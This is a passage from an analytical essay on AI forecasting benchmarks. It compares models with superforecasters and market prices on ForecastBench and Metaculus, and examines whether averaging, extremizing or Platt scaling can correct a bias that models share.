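$$\text{Brier Index} = 100 \times (1 - \sqrt{\text{Brier score}}).$$

Always answering 50% gives an index of 50, and perfect foresight gives 100. The index differs from the percentage of questions answered correctly. A forecaster who says 51% for every event that happens and 49% for every event that doesn't is always on the right side of 50%, but has an index of only 51.

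Kučinskas and colleagues state that the index, like the Brier score, rewards honest probabilities. A reader points out in a comment under their post that this may fail for a single question. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% has an expected index of 58, but a forecast of 100% has an expected index of 70. The problem nearly disappears over hundreds of questions, because luck then has little effect on the average Brier score.

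### The parity result of July 2026

When Karger and colleagues released ForecastBench in 2024, expert forecasters beat the best model (p = 0.01). The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from *superforecasters*, people who had proved highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. The top system came from Cassi AI, and others came from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first model to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

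This was sooner than the institute's trend line suggested in March, when the estimated date for parity was May 2027, although the 95% interval began in April 2026.

For Cassi, the test of equal accuracy gave p = 0.41, and for the xAI and Google DeepMind systems it gave between 0.14 and 0.16. The data are therefore consistent with equal accuracy but don't establish it. The Forecasting Research Institute also warns that the superforecasters last made forecasts in 2024. Comparing them with systems that answered different questions up to two years later requires a statistical adjustment, which becomes less reliable as time passes.

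The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 but doesn't appear to have published results from it by early December. Alexander (2026) was still citing the July finding on 19 November in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*.

### What copying the price would score

In August, Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked out how well a forecaster would do by submitting the price unchanged. The analysis used 423,396 forecasts on settled market questions and the benchmark's own scoring code. On these questions, ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty by comparing each forecaster with the market:

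$$\text{Index} = 100 \times \left(1 - \sqrt{B - M + C}\right)$$

Here $B$ is the forecaster's Brier score, $M$ is the market's Brier score on the same questions, and $C$ is the market's average Brier score on all settled market questions. On 57 questions, the superforecasters' $B$ was 0.083 and $M$ was 0.100. In August $C$ was 0.077, so their index was 75.6.

A forecaster who matched the price on the day forecasts were due would have $B = M$ and an index of 72.26. The price in the prompt is ten days older, and its Brier score is about 0.008 worse. Repeating that older price gives an index of 70.93, the copier line.

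| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50 |
| ForecastBench's baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same baseline models, with the price | 68.1 |
| The price in the prompt, repeated | 70.93 |
| The price on the due date, repeated | 72.26 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

The price improved the baseline models' scores in 29 of 30 runs. But the models still scored lower than they would have by copying the price, so their own adjustments made the forecasts worse on average.

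Without the price, these models may have done even worse than the comparison with 50 suggests, because most events in such questions don't happen. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, 15% of the events in the 500 ForecastBench questions happened, so answering 15% every time would have given an index of about 64. The comparison is rough because the two sets of questions differ, but it suggests that the baseline models failed to use even a simple base rate.

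Dominus then tested 527 entries with at least 50 settled market questions each. After correction for the number of tests, 442 did significantly worse than the market and none did significantly better. The article describes the 442 as losing to the price they were shown, but the test uses the price on the due date, which no prompt included. An entry that exactly copied the older price in its prompt would do slightly worse than the market on this test and might be among the 442. On the leaderboard, which more fairly compares entries with the price in the prompt, 204 of 273 scored at or below the copier line.

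Cassi and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market. Their Brier scores were better than the due-date price's by 0.022 and 0.017, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017 before correction. Dominus argues that these two need no correction because other people had singled them out weeks earlier. This argument is strong for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human standard from the start. It is weaker for Cassi, which the institute singled out because it already led the leaderboard, probably based on many of the same questions, so some of its lead may be luck.

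Scores from different dates aren't comparable either. Between April and August, the superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although they had made no new forecasts. The market was less accurate on the newly settled questions, which raised $C$ and lowered everyone's index. The copier line also depends on the questions. On the set used in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), repeating the market price gives an index of about 81.5.

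### Why resemblance isn't proof of copying

Some models clearly copy the consensus. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* quotes the ForecastBench team's finding that forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts. GPT-4.5 submitted the exact price for 26 of 122 questions, and its median difference from the price was half a percentage point.

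For most other entries, the only observable sign of copying is that the forecasts resemble the market price. Of 531 sets of forecasts, 77 had a correlation with the market price above 0.95. One anonymous entry near the top of the leaderboard was within half a percentage point of the price on 67% of questions. But about half of the market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. If the market gives a treaty a 1% chance of being signed next week, a system that reads that talks have ended will also forecast about 1%, even without seeing the price.

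Dominus adds that outside teams don't publish their prompts and that the analysis compares forecasts with a price ten days newer than the one ForecastBench supplies. A close match could mean that a system used the supplied price, looked up a live one or reached a similar estimate from the same public facts.

The superforecasters also saw the market price with all 90 of their market questions, and one forecaster wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right". Using the price was sensible, since ignoring a good price would throw away evidence. Their lead over the market therefore shows what they added to the price, and the same is true of any system that had it.

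This suggests a better test of judgment, which is whether combining a system's forecast with the price beats the price alone. A system can pass even if it is less accurate than the market, as long as it makes different mistakes. The results are mixed:

- On a set of more liquid markets, where the price beat the system in *AIA Forecaster* (2025), the best combination gave about a third of the weight to the system and did better than either forecast alone. On ForecastBench, the same system beat the price, and adding the price didn't help.
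- In ForecastGym, Tao and colleagues gave the models 20% of the weight and the market 80%. The Brier score was 0.179, compared with 0.176 for the market alone.
- *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from a little-known group, covers 25 ForecastBench rounds. As the title suggests, it finds that leading models add almost nothing to a liquid market's price, whereas the superforecasters added much more in their single round.

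*AIA Forecaster* has the most encouraging result, but its ForecastBench test used questions that were already settled. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's research, notes that about 1.65% of AIA Forecaster's search results leaked later information. Even this small share could help the system in a close contest with the market.

The same review describes how Metaculus used software to find a prompt that brought GPT-4.1's forecasts closer to the human crowd's. In the next live tournament, the new prompt scored lower than the original, averaging 2.76 points per question compared with 4.71. Nobody has established why, and a difference of two points could be noise.

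### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions to governments, companies and charities, so it would lose business if people believed AI could do the same work. Its objections still deserve an answer, and some are caveats that the institute itself made.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that the human scores come from one exercise in July 2024, in which superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally work in teams and revise their estimates as news arrives, and the article cites research in which teams consistently beat individuals. If so, the benchmark shows parity with superforecasters working in worse conditions than usual.

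Good Judgment also doubts that market questions test judgment about unusual events. Two of the institute's own examples were whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Sports statistics and climate records provide much of the information needed to answer both. This weakens the case for treating a lead on market questions as a landmark, but it doesn't show that the AI systems copied anything.

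Good Judgment's main evidence on copying is a *Financial Times* test of forecasts of the US central bank's interest-rate decisions. An AI system did only as well as the market, and according to its written reasoning for one decision, it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". That reasoning is useful evidence because it shows where the system got its estimate. Superforecasters did better in September 2025, when they gave a rate cut a 100% chance while the market's estimate was in the low 90s. This is much weaker evidence, because a single cut can't show whether 100% was a better probability than 92%.

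In November, Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reported Brier scores of 0.086 for its forecasters and 0.101 for the market on 16 races, before Alaska's count was complete. The comparison included no AI systems. The superforecasters had been more confident than the market in the Democrats who won in Iowa, Ohio and Michigan. Errors in such races tend to run in the same direction, so the 16 results provide less evidence than 16 independent tests would.

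### Metaculus's contest between bots and professionals

Metaculus runs a contest that compares automated systems, or *bots*, with recent human forecasts. Three times a year, the bots answer several hundred new questions, and ten professional forecasters with strong records on the site answer some of them. Metaculus picks the ten bots that did best on the questions the professionals didn't answer and compares that team with the professionals.

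The comparison uses a log score. On a yes-or-no question that resolves yes, the bots' score is

$$100 \times \ln\left(\frac{\text{bot team's probability}}{\text{professionals' probability}}\right).$$

Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals led by only 0.26 points per question. If every question were of this kind, this lead would mean that the professionals gave the actual outcome a probability about 0.26% higher in relative terms, such as 60.16% instead of 60%. The p-value was 0.935, which means that if the two teams were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about 94% of the time.

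| Round | Professionals' lead, points per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | 11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | 8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | 17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | 20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

Good Judgment's July article cited Metaculus as reporting that professionals led "by a large margin", but that was true only of the first four rounds. The spring and summer gaps are too small to show which team is better. In the spring, the 95% interval for the gap ran from a professional lead of 4.87 points to a bot lead of 2.37. The professionals did better on 64% of the spring questions, but when the bots won, they often won by more.

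Individual professionals are still ahead of individual bots. In the summer, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. The near-tie is therefore between the professionals and the bots as teams.

The bots had much less opportunity to copy than on ForecastBench. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes a private tournament for the professionals, who could see and discuss each other's forecasts. The bots could not see those forecasts, and each question was open to bots for only an hour and a half.

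Earlier rounds had similar rules. In 2024, Metaculus hid its crowd forecast while the questions were open to bots. In early 2025, according to Wilson and Bash, it hid the professionals' forecasts and those from a separate human tournament that shared some of the questions. Metaculus (2026) announced that some questions in the summer 2026 round would come from the main site, where ordinary users also forecast, but didn't say whether bots could see the crowd's forecast on them. Given the spring rules, the bots probably couldn't see the professionals' forecasts.

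None of these rules stops a bot from finding a consensus forecast elsewhere. Metaculus's own bots search the internet before they forecast, and a search about an election or a central bank can easily return betting odds. The contest is therefore much better at preventing bots from copying their opponents than from copying a consensus.

### What the scores reveal about pretrained models

Cassi's entry is a system built around language models. It breaks a question into smaller ones, writes search queries, filters the results for relevance and date, collects forecasts from several models and has another model analyse their reasoning before it gives a final number. Its score measures all of these steps together, so it can't show what probability any of the models would have formed from training text alone.

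The baseline models' 51.5 is closer to such an estimate. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, they receive no news and make only one forecast per question. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) found the same pattern on a different set of questions. The two models without retrieval scored about as well as a constant forecast, while the five best models, all with retrieval, had an index of 57 to 58. On 54 questions with a matching Polymarket contract, six models with retrieval scored between 1.8 points below the market and 2.7 points above it.

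The paper's explanation is that a price already reflects what traders have learned from public information, and that retrieval lets a model gather the same information itself. If that is right, systems can match a market without copying its price, but most of their accuracy on current events comes from text they read at answer time, and little from how they weighed older text during pretraining.

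Poor scores without retrieval don't show that pretraining pools sources badly. If a treaty negotiation started after a model's training cutoff, the model has seen no sources about it to pool and can at best estimate how often similar negotiations succeed. The baseline models have also gone through post-training, and some reason before answering, so their scores don't reflect pretraining alone.

Reasoning appears to affect scores a good deal. In the spring contest, Metaculus ran eight models at both a standard setting and one that allowed more reasoning, and all eight scored higher with more reasoning. GPT-5.1 averaged 11.3 points with more reasoning and 4.6 at the standard setting. The eight comparisons used the same questions, so they aren't fully independent, but they support the view that later stages have a large effect on the final probability.

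The software around the model also improves scores. In autumn 2025, the five best bots beat simple versions of themselves by 5 to 11 points per question. *AI forecasting in 2026* equates this with about nine months of progress in the underlying models. The review also reports that removing the AIA Forecaster's search tool made its Brier score 3.6 times as high in a live test. A high leaderboard rank is therefore good evidence about a system with search, several models and perhaps a market price, but much weaker evidence about the answer a chatbot gives when somebody simply asks it for a probability.

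### Questions that nobody can score yet

All these contests depend on questions that settle soon. ForecastBench includes some that run for up to ten years, but Good Judgment notes that most of the questions settled so far had short horizons. Many important questions are harder still, such as whether advanced AI will cause a catastrophe in the next few decades. For such questions, a model has no reliable market price to copy, and the outcome will be known too late to help correct its forecast.

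Even the eventual outcome might be weak evidence of which forecast was better. Suppose one model gives an AI catastrophe by 2050 a 1% chance and another gives it 10%. If none happens, the first model has a Brier score of 0.0001 and the second 0.01. But that outcome was 99% likely on the first forecast and 90% likely on the second, so it favours the first by a factor of only 1.1. A prediction market wouldn't solve the problem, because traders have little reason to bet on a disaster after which they might be unable to collect.

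Outcome training can't directly fix long-term forecasts of catastrophe, so the balance of the training text could influence them more than it influences forecasts of next month's inflation. That balance is hard to interpret, because people who expect a catastrophe have more reason to write about it than people who don't. A model's "10%" could come from that text, from what post-training rewarded as a sensible answer, or from an argument the model has just written, and a good score on short-term questions doesn't show which.

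Skill at ordinary questions also may not carry over to questions about AI progress. Alexander reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of that progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, and it then solved one. A single surprise like this is little evidence of bias, since events with a 5% chance do happen, but repeated errors in the same direction do suggest it. Some experts Alexander spoke to disagree that AI is a special case.

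AI systems also do poorly on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Its researchers now use the strategy game *Freeciv* as a substitute for the real world. They can replay a saved game many times to see how often each outcome occurs, then change one decision and measure the effect. This gives them true probabilities to score forecasts against, although only for the game.

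Without waiting for an outcome, researchers can measure how much a model's answer changes with the wording of the prompt. None of the tournaments or studies described here measured this for the chance of an AI catastrophe. The closest evidence comes from questions with known outcomes, where researchers could check which wording gave better forecasts. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found that models forecast less accurately when the prompt presented the task as a fictional narrative, even with the same news articles. Schoenegger and colleagues' Bayesian prompt also made forecasts worse.

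A sound test for the long-range question would keep the event fixed. "AI kills a tenth of humanity" and "humans lose control of AI" are different events, so a model should give them different probabilities. But the chance that a precisely defined catastrophe happens by 2050 and the chance that it doesn't should add up to 100%, and the chance by 2050 can't be lower than the chance by 2040. Researchers could ask for each of these probabilities many times, in separate conversations and in several equivalent wordings, to separate the effect of wording from random variation. Large contradictions would show that the model has no stable estimate, but consistent answers wouldn't show that its estimate is right, because a model that always gives 1% and 99% would pass, and so would one that always gives 30% and 70%.

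## Does averaging many forecasts remove a shared slant?

Many of the best systems in these tournaments combine several forecasts for each question, which usually improves the score. Whether combining can also remove a slant the models picked up from one-sided text depends on how the forecasts differ. A developer can ask one model the same question many times, ask several models, or supply different evidence for each forecast.

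### What an average can remove

Call the difference between a forecast and the event probability its error. Suppose that $n$ forecasts have errors with the same spread (standard deviation) $s$, and that any two of the errors have a correlation of $r$. The variance of the averaged error is then

$$s^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{n}\right).$$

Adding forecasts shrinks only the term containing $n$. With $s = 0.2$, $r = 0.6$ and ten forecasts, the variance is $0.04 \times 0.64 = 0.0256$, so the spread falls from 0.20 to 0.16. Infinitely many forecasts would reduce it only to 0.155.

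| Correlation between errors | Spread, 1 forecast | 2 forecasts | 10 forecasts | 100 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

Two forecasts with a correlation of 0.3 are about as good as ten with a correlation of 0.6, so finding a different kind of forecaster can help more than adding many similar ones.

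The formula describes only how errors scatter around their mean. If the forecasts also share a bias, meaning that they are too high (or too low) on average across questions, their average has the same bias. Suppose the chance of a treaty being signed is 40%, but the models' forecasts scatter around 70% because that is the balance of views in the text. Averaging a thousand of them gives a result very close to 70%, which is still about 30 percentage points too high.

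The average forecast's Brier score is better than the forecasters' mean score by exactly the mean squared distance of their forecasts from the average. For forecasts of 60%, 70% and 80%, the improvement is 0.0067, whether or not the event happens. The improvement depends only on how much the forecasts differ, not on how wrong they all are. The rule also guarantees only that the average beats a typical forecaster in the group, so the best one may still do better.

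### Asking one model many times

A model can give a different forecast each time it answers the same question, because it samples its words at random and, if it can search, may run different searches. *AIA Forecaster*, from the investment firm Bridgewater, describes a system in which ten agents research each question separately, and compares several ways of combining their ten forecasts on a set of ForecastBench questions.

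| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One forecast chosen at random | 0.1182 |
| Mean of ten | 0.1140 |
| Median of ten | 0.1138 |
| A model picks the best of the ten | 0.1191 |
| A model reads the ten and writes its own forecast | 0.1168 |
| A model searches for facts to settle disagreements | 0.1125 |

By the rule above, a gain of 0.0042 from taking the mean implies that the runs were typically about 6.5 percentage points from their average. Averaging could remove only that disagreement. The remaining 0.1140 comes from errors that the ten runs shared and from real uncertainty about the events. On a larger set of market questions, the first five forecasts produced most of the gain, and going up to fifteen added little.

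Asking a model to judge the ten forecasts gave worse results than simple averaging, and the developers noticed that the model gave too much weight to outliers. The *supervisor* in the last row instead looks for points on which the ten runs disagree, runs new searches to settle them, and changes the average only when it is highly confident.

The supervisor beats the plain mean by only 0.0015. *AIA Forecaster* gives two different scores for a single forecast, 0.1182 and 0.1199, which suggests that differences of this size may be noise. The supervisor also starts from disagreements among the ten runs, so nothing prompts it to check an assumption they all share.

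Murphy (2026) briefly tried a similar aggregator in *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* and found it worse than a simple mean. Murphy's system, the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, searches for up to ten steps. After each step, the model updates a short record of its beliefs, which contains a probability, the main evidence on each side and the open questions. The system does this five times from scratch and combines the results.

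Repeating the forecast helped less than search or a record of beliefs did. On 400 ForecastBench questions, using five trials instead of one raised the Brier Index by 1.2 points. In a separate comparison, removing the record of beliefs lowered it by 3.0 points and removing search lowered it by 4.6.

One of Murphy's examples shows how repeated runs can end up with different evidence. The question was whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In only one of five trials, the model found that the site used fixed map images, which take a long time to update, and lowered its forecast from 65% to 28%. The name didn't appear in time, so this sceptical forecast was the most accurate, but a simple average gives it only a fifth of the weight.

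### Asking for several estimates in one answer

An alternative that uses less computation is to have a model write several estimates in a single answer. People can sometimes improve their accuracy by guessing twice and averaging, particularly if they wait between guesses. When a model lists five numbers in one answer, the earlier ones can influence the later ones, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

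Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested this with recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. In one example, a model read about a keen birdwatcher and estimated the chance that he was a long-haul truck driver who belonged to a birdwatching club. Its direct estimate was 2%. When asked for five weighted estimates, it gave numbers from 0.5% to 5%, with a weighted average of 1.925%.

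The first stage covered well-known biases, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number or by knowing how things turned out. Of 45 tests planned in advance, 11 confirmed a difference in the predicted direction. Only one of these differences exceeded the minimum Jhang had set in advance as large enough to matter, and in that case asking for several estimates had increased the error.

A later experiment measured the effect of asking for weights separately from the effect of using them. Asking for weights raised the average error on problems that require Bayes's theorem by 2.75 percentage points, and increased two measures of error due to a question's framing by 2.05 and 3.88 points. But when Jhang compared the weighted and plain averages of the same five numbers, their errors differed by less than 0.07 points, so the request had apparently changed the numbers the models wrote.

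None of these tasks involved forecasting real events, where the result could be different. Still, they give little reason to expect that five numbers in one answer would correct a slant they all share.

### Asking different models

Models from different companies should have more varied errors than repeated runs of one model. But the companies train their models on much of the same public text and may post-train them in similar ways.

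*The Oracle's Fingerprint* tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 settled Metaculus questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. The study compares this with correlations of 0.1–0.3 between human forecasters in earlier research, and concludes that the three models work like "a single oracle with noise".

That conclusion is too strong, because the study measures error as the forecast minus the outcome. Every forecaster faces the same outcome, which raises the correlation even if their mistakes are unrelated. For example, suppose two forecasters' answers vary independently around 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, on events that happen half the time. Their errors would have a correlation of 0.96. The 0.77 therefore can't be used directly as $r$ in the formula above.

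The published figures also imply that averaging the three models' forecasts would have improved accuracy considerably. The models' Brier scores were 0.183, 0.161 and 0.182. Combining these with the reported biases and correlations gives a score of about 0.150 for the average forecast, which is better than any of the three. Some of this gain may come from leakage, since one model may have memorized an outcome that the others hadn't.

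All three models gave "yes" too high a probability, by 12, 7 and 14 percentage points on average, so their average forecast is 11 points too high. Adding more models would remove this bias only if some of them gave "yes" too low a probability by a similar amount.

Tests with several wrong answers per question can show whether two models make the same mistake or different ones. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one collection of tests and 60% on another, about double the rate expected by chance or higher. Two related Llama models agreed 97% of the time. More accurate models also had more correlated errors, so an ensemble of only the best models may have less variety.

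*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even more agreement on legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

Weak models could have lowered the accuracy of that vote, but they probably don't fully explain the result. If 15 models made independent errors and each was right only 75% of the time, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. These figures show that models share misconceptions on legal questions, which have settled answers, but they don't measure how similar the models' errors are on unsettled events.

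### Bigger teams of forecasters

In 2024, Schoenegger and others combined forecasts from 12 language models into a "silicon crowd", which, according to Murphy, matched the accuracy of a human crowd. Murphy also tried combining models with the same architecture but found no improvement, and takes this as a sign that the gains require real diversity.

The Metaculus contest between bots and professionals is a newer test with many more forecasters. Wilson reports that in summer 2026, a team of the ten best bots scored 0.26 points per question below the professionals, while a team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 points below them. Teams of 30 or more did worse than the top ten. If every question were yes-or-no, a gap of 12.08 points would mean that the team gave the actual outcome about 53% where the professionals gave it 60%. In the spring round, performance also began to decline once teams grew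 beyond about ten bots.

The larger teams also contained weaker bots, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. Choosing members by their past record evidently helped more than adding members. For yes-or-no questions, Metaculus uses the team's median forecast, which a few terrible forecasts barely change. But if most of the 274 bots make a similar mistake, the median will reflect it.

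### Reading each document separately

The third approach changes the evidence instead of the forecaster. *The Corroboration Illusion* tested a simple version of this on the 500 questions where retrieved news had raised Qwen's forecasts too far. The model made one forecast for each relevant article and one with no article, and the system took the median. This improved the Brier score from 0.250 to 0.222.

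According to the paper, the gain comes from reading the articles separately, which removes Qwen's tendency to give higher forecasts when it reads more articles at once. Some of the gain may also come from including the forecast made without news in the median. With only one relevant article, for instance, the median is halfway between the forecasts made with and without it. Qwen was more accurate without news, so moving back towards that forecast should help.

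Even so, 0.222 is much worse than the 0.159 that Qwen scored with no news. Reporting bias still affects each forecast, and taking the median doesn't remove it.

Reading articles separately can also give a repeated claim too much weight. Suppose seven of ten articles about a treaty repeat a government press release, and three report independently that parliament will reject it. If the model forecasts an 80% chance of approval after each of the seven and 30% after each of the three, the median forecast is 80%. A model that read all ten articles together could in principle notice the copying or combine facts from different articles. Grouping the articles by origin and making one forecast per origin would avoid some of this problem.

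### Extremizing and Platt scaling

*Extremizing* corrects the underconfidence that averaging tends to create by pushing the combined forecast away from 50%. *AIA Forecaster* gives the formula

$$\ln\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p} = \frac{d}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i},$$

where $p_i$ are the individual forecasts, $\hat p$ is the combined one and $d$ controls the size of the push. The formula averages the logarithms of the odds and multiplies the result by $d$. If every forecast is 70%, the odds are 2.33 to one. With $d = \sqrt3 \approx 1.73$, the value used in *AIA Forecaster*, the new odds are $2.33^{1.73} = 4.34$ to one, or 81%. Likewise, 40% becomes 33%, while 50% stays where it is. For a yes-or-no event, this is the same operation as lowering the temperature, with $d = 1/\tau$.

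Moving a forecast from 70% to 81% improves the expected Brier score only if such events happen more than about 76% of the time, the midpoint between the two. That depends on how much separate evidence the forecasts contain. For the two forecasters from earlier who both said 80%, $d = 2$ gives the correct answer, 94%, if their clues were independent, but $d$ should be 1 if they saw the same clue.

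Repeated runs of one model share most of their evidence, so by this reasoning they need little extremizing. *AIA Forecaster* justifies extremizing differently, arguing that language models hedge. A model might give 60% when the right answer is 85%, probably because post-training rewards cautious answers.

*Platt scaling* is a more flexible correction, which one applies to a single forecast or to an average:

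$$\ln\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p} = a\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + b.$$

The slope $a$ works like $d$. Values above 1 push forecasts away from 50%, and values below 1 pull them towards it. The intercept $b$ moves all the forecasts in one direction, so it can correct a shared bias. Suppose events forecast at 33% happen 15% of the time. With a slope of 1, an intercept of −1.03 turns 33% into 15%, and also turns 70% into 45%. Developers usually fit $a$ and $b$ to past forecasts with known outcomes.

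### What the corrections added in two systems

In *AIA Forecaster*, Platt scaling with a slope of $\sqrt3$ and no fitted intercept improved the mean forecast's Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. This gain of 0.0064 is larger than the 0.0042 from averaging ten runs. Fitting the correction to the same set of questions, leaving out each question in turn, gave a score of 0.1071. Fitting it to an older dataset gave 0.1104, which preserved only a little over half of the gain.

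The superforecasters' scores on the benchmark also improved when the developers pushed the forecasts towards 0% or 100%, with a best slope of 1.72. Hedging caused by post-training can't explain this improvement in human forecasts. The forecasts may have needed extremizing for the usual reason, that the forecasters had different information, but this set of questions may also have had few surprises, which would reward anyone for being bolder.

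Murphy's system also multiplies the average log odds by a constant, but the constant can't exceed 1, so it can pull forecasts towards 50% but not push them towards 0% or 100%. On 113 questions from a 2025 Metaculus contest, pulling forecasts towards 50% improved both the Brier score and a log score by softening confident forecasts that turned out wrong. On ForecastBench, the tuning procedure chose a constant of 1, which leaves the average unchanged. There, averaging log odds instead of probabilities raised the Brier Index by only 0.2 points, which was not significant.

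Murphy then applied Platt scaling with a separate intercept for each question source, because the model tended to be overconfident on Polymarket questions and underconfident on some statistical ones.

| System, with market prices and base rates supplied | Brier Index before Platt scaling | After |
|---|---|---|
| Full system with search | 73.4 | 73.8 |
| One model without search or tools | 65.3 | 68.0 |

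The improvement was significant for the model without search but not for the full system, although the paper's abstract says that both pulling forecasts in and calibrating them brought significant gains. A single curve for all sources hardly helped the model without search, partly because some kinds of question almost never resolve "yes" and the curve moved forecasts on these questions that were already correctly close to zero.

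Results from the two systems suggest that extremizing shouldn't be a default for language models. One system's forecasts needed to move much closer to 0% or 100%, while the other's needed no adjustment on ForecastBench and needed to move closer to 50% on the Metaculus questions.

### Applying the methods to a slanted forecast

In the earlier example, the model that repeats the balance of the text gives treaties a 70% chance of being signed, but governments sign only 40% of them. Repeated runs of that model might scatter independently around 70% with a spread of 7 points.

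| Method | Typical forecast | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 70%, give or take 7 points | 0.335 |
| Average of ten runs | 70%, give or take 2 points | 0.330 |
| Average, extremized with $d = \sqrt3$ | 81% | 0.410 |
| Average, with an intercept fitted to past treaties | 40% | 0.240 |

Averaging removes the scatter between runs, which was a tiny part of the problem, and extremizing makes the slant worse. Only the fitted intercept removes the slant, and fitting it requires forecasts about similar treaties whose outcomes are known. If the model is new or the event has no close precedents, there may be no such forecasts.

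A single intercept also can't correct errors in different directions, as with the treaties and court rulings that a model rated equally likely. A separate intercept for each topic would help. But if ten models trained on the same text give every treaty a 70% chance, separating the likely signings from the unlikely ones requires information that the text left out or the models underweighted, such as a count of how members of parliament intend to vote.
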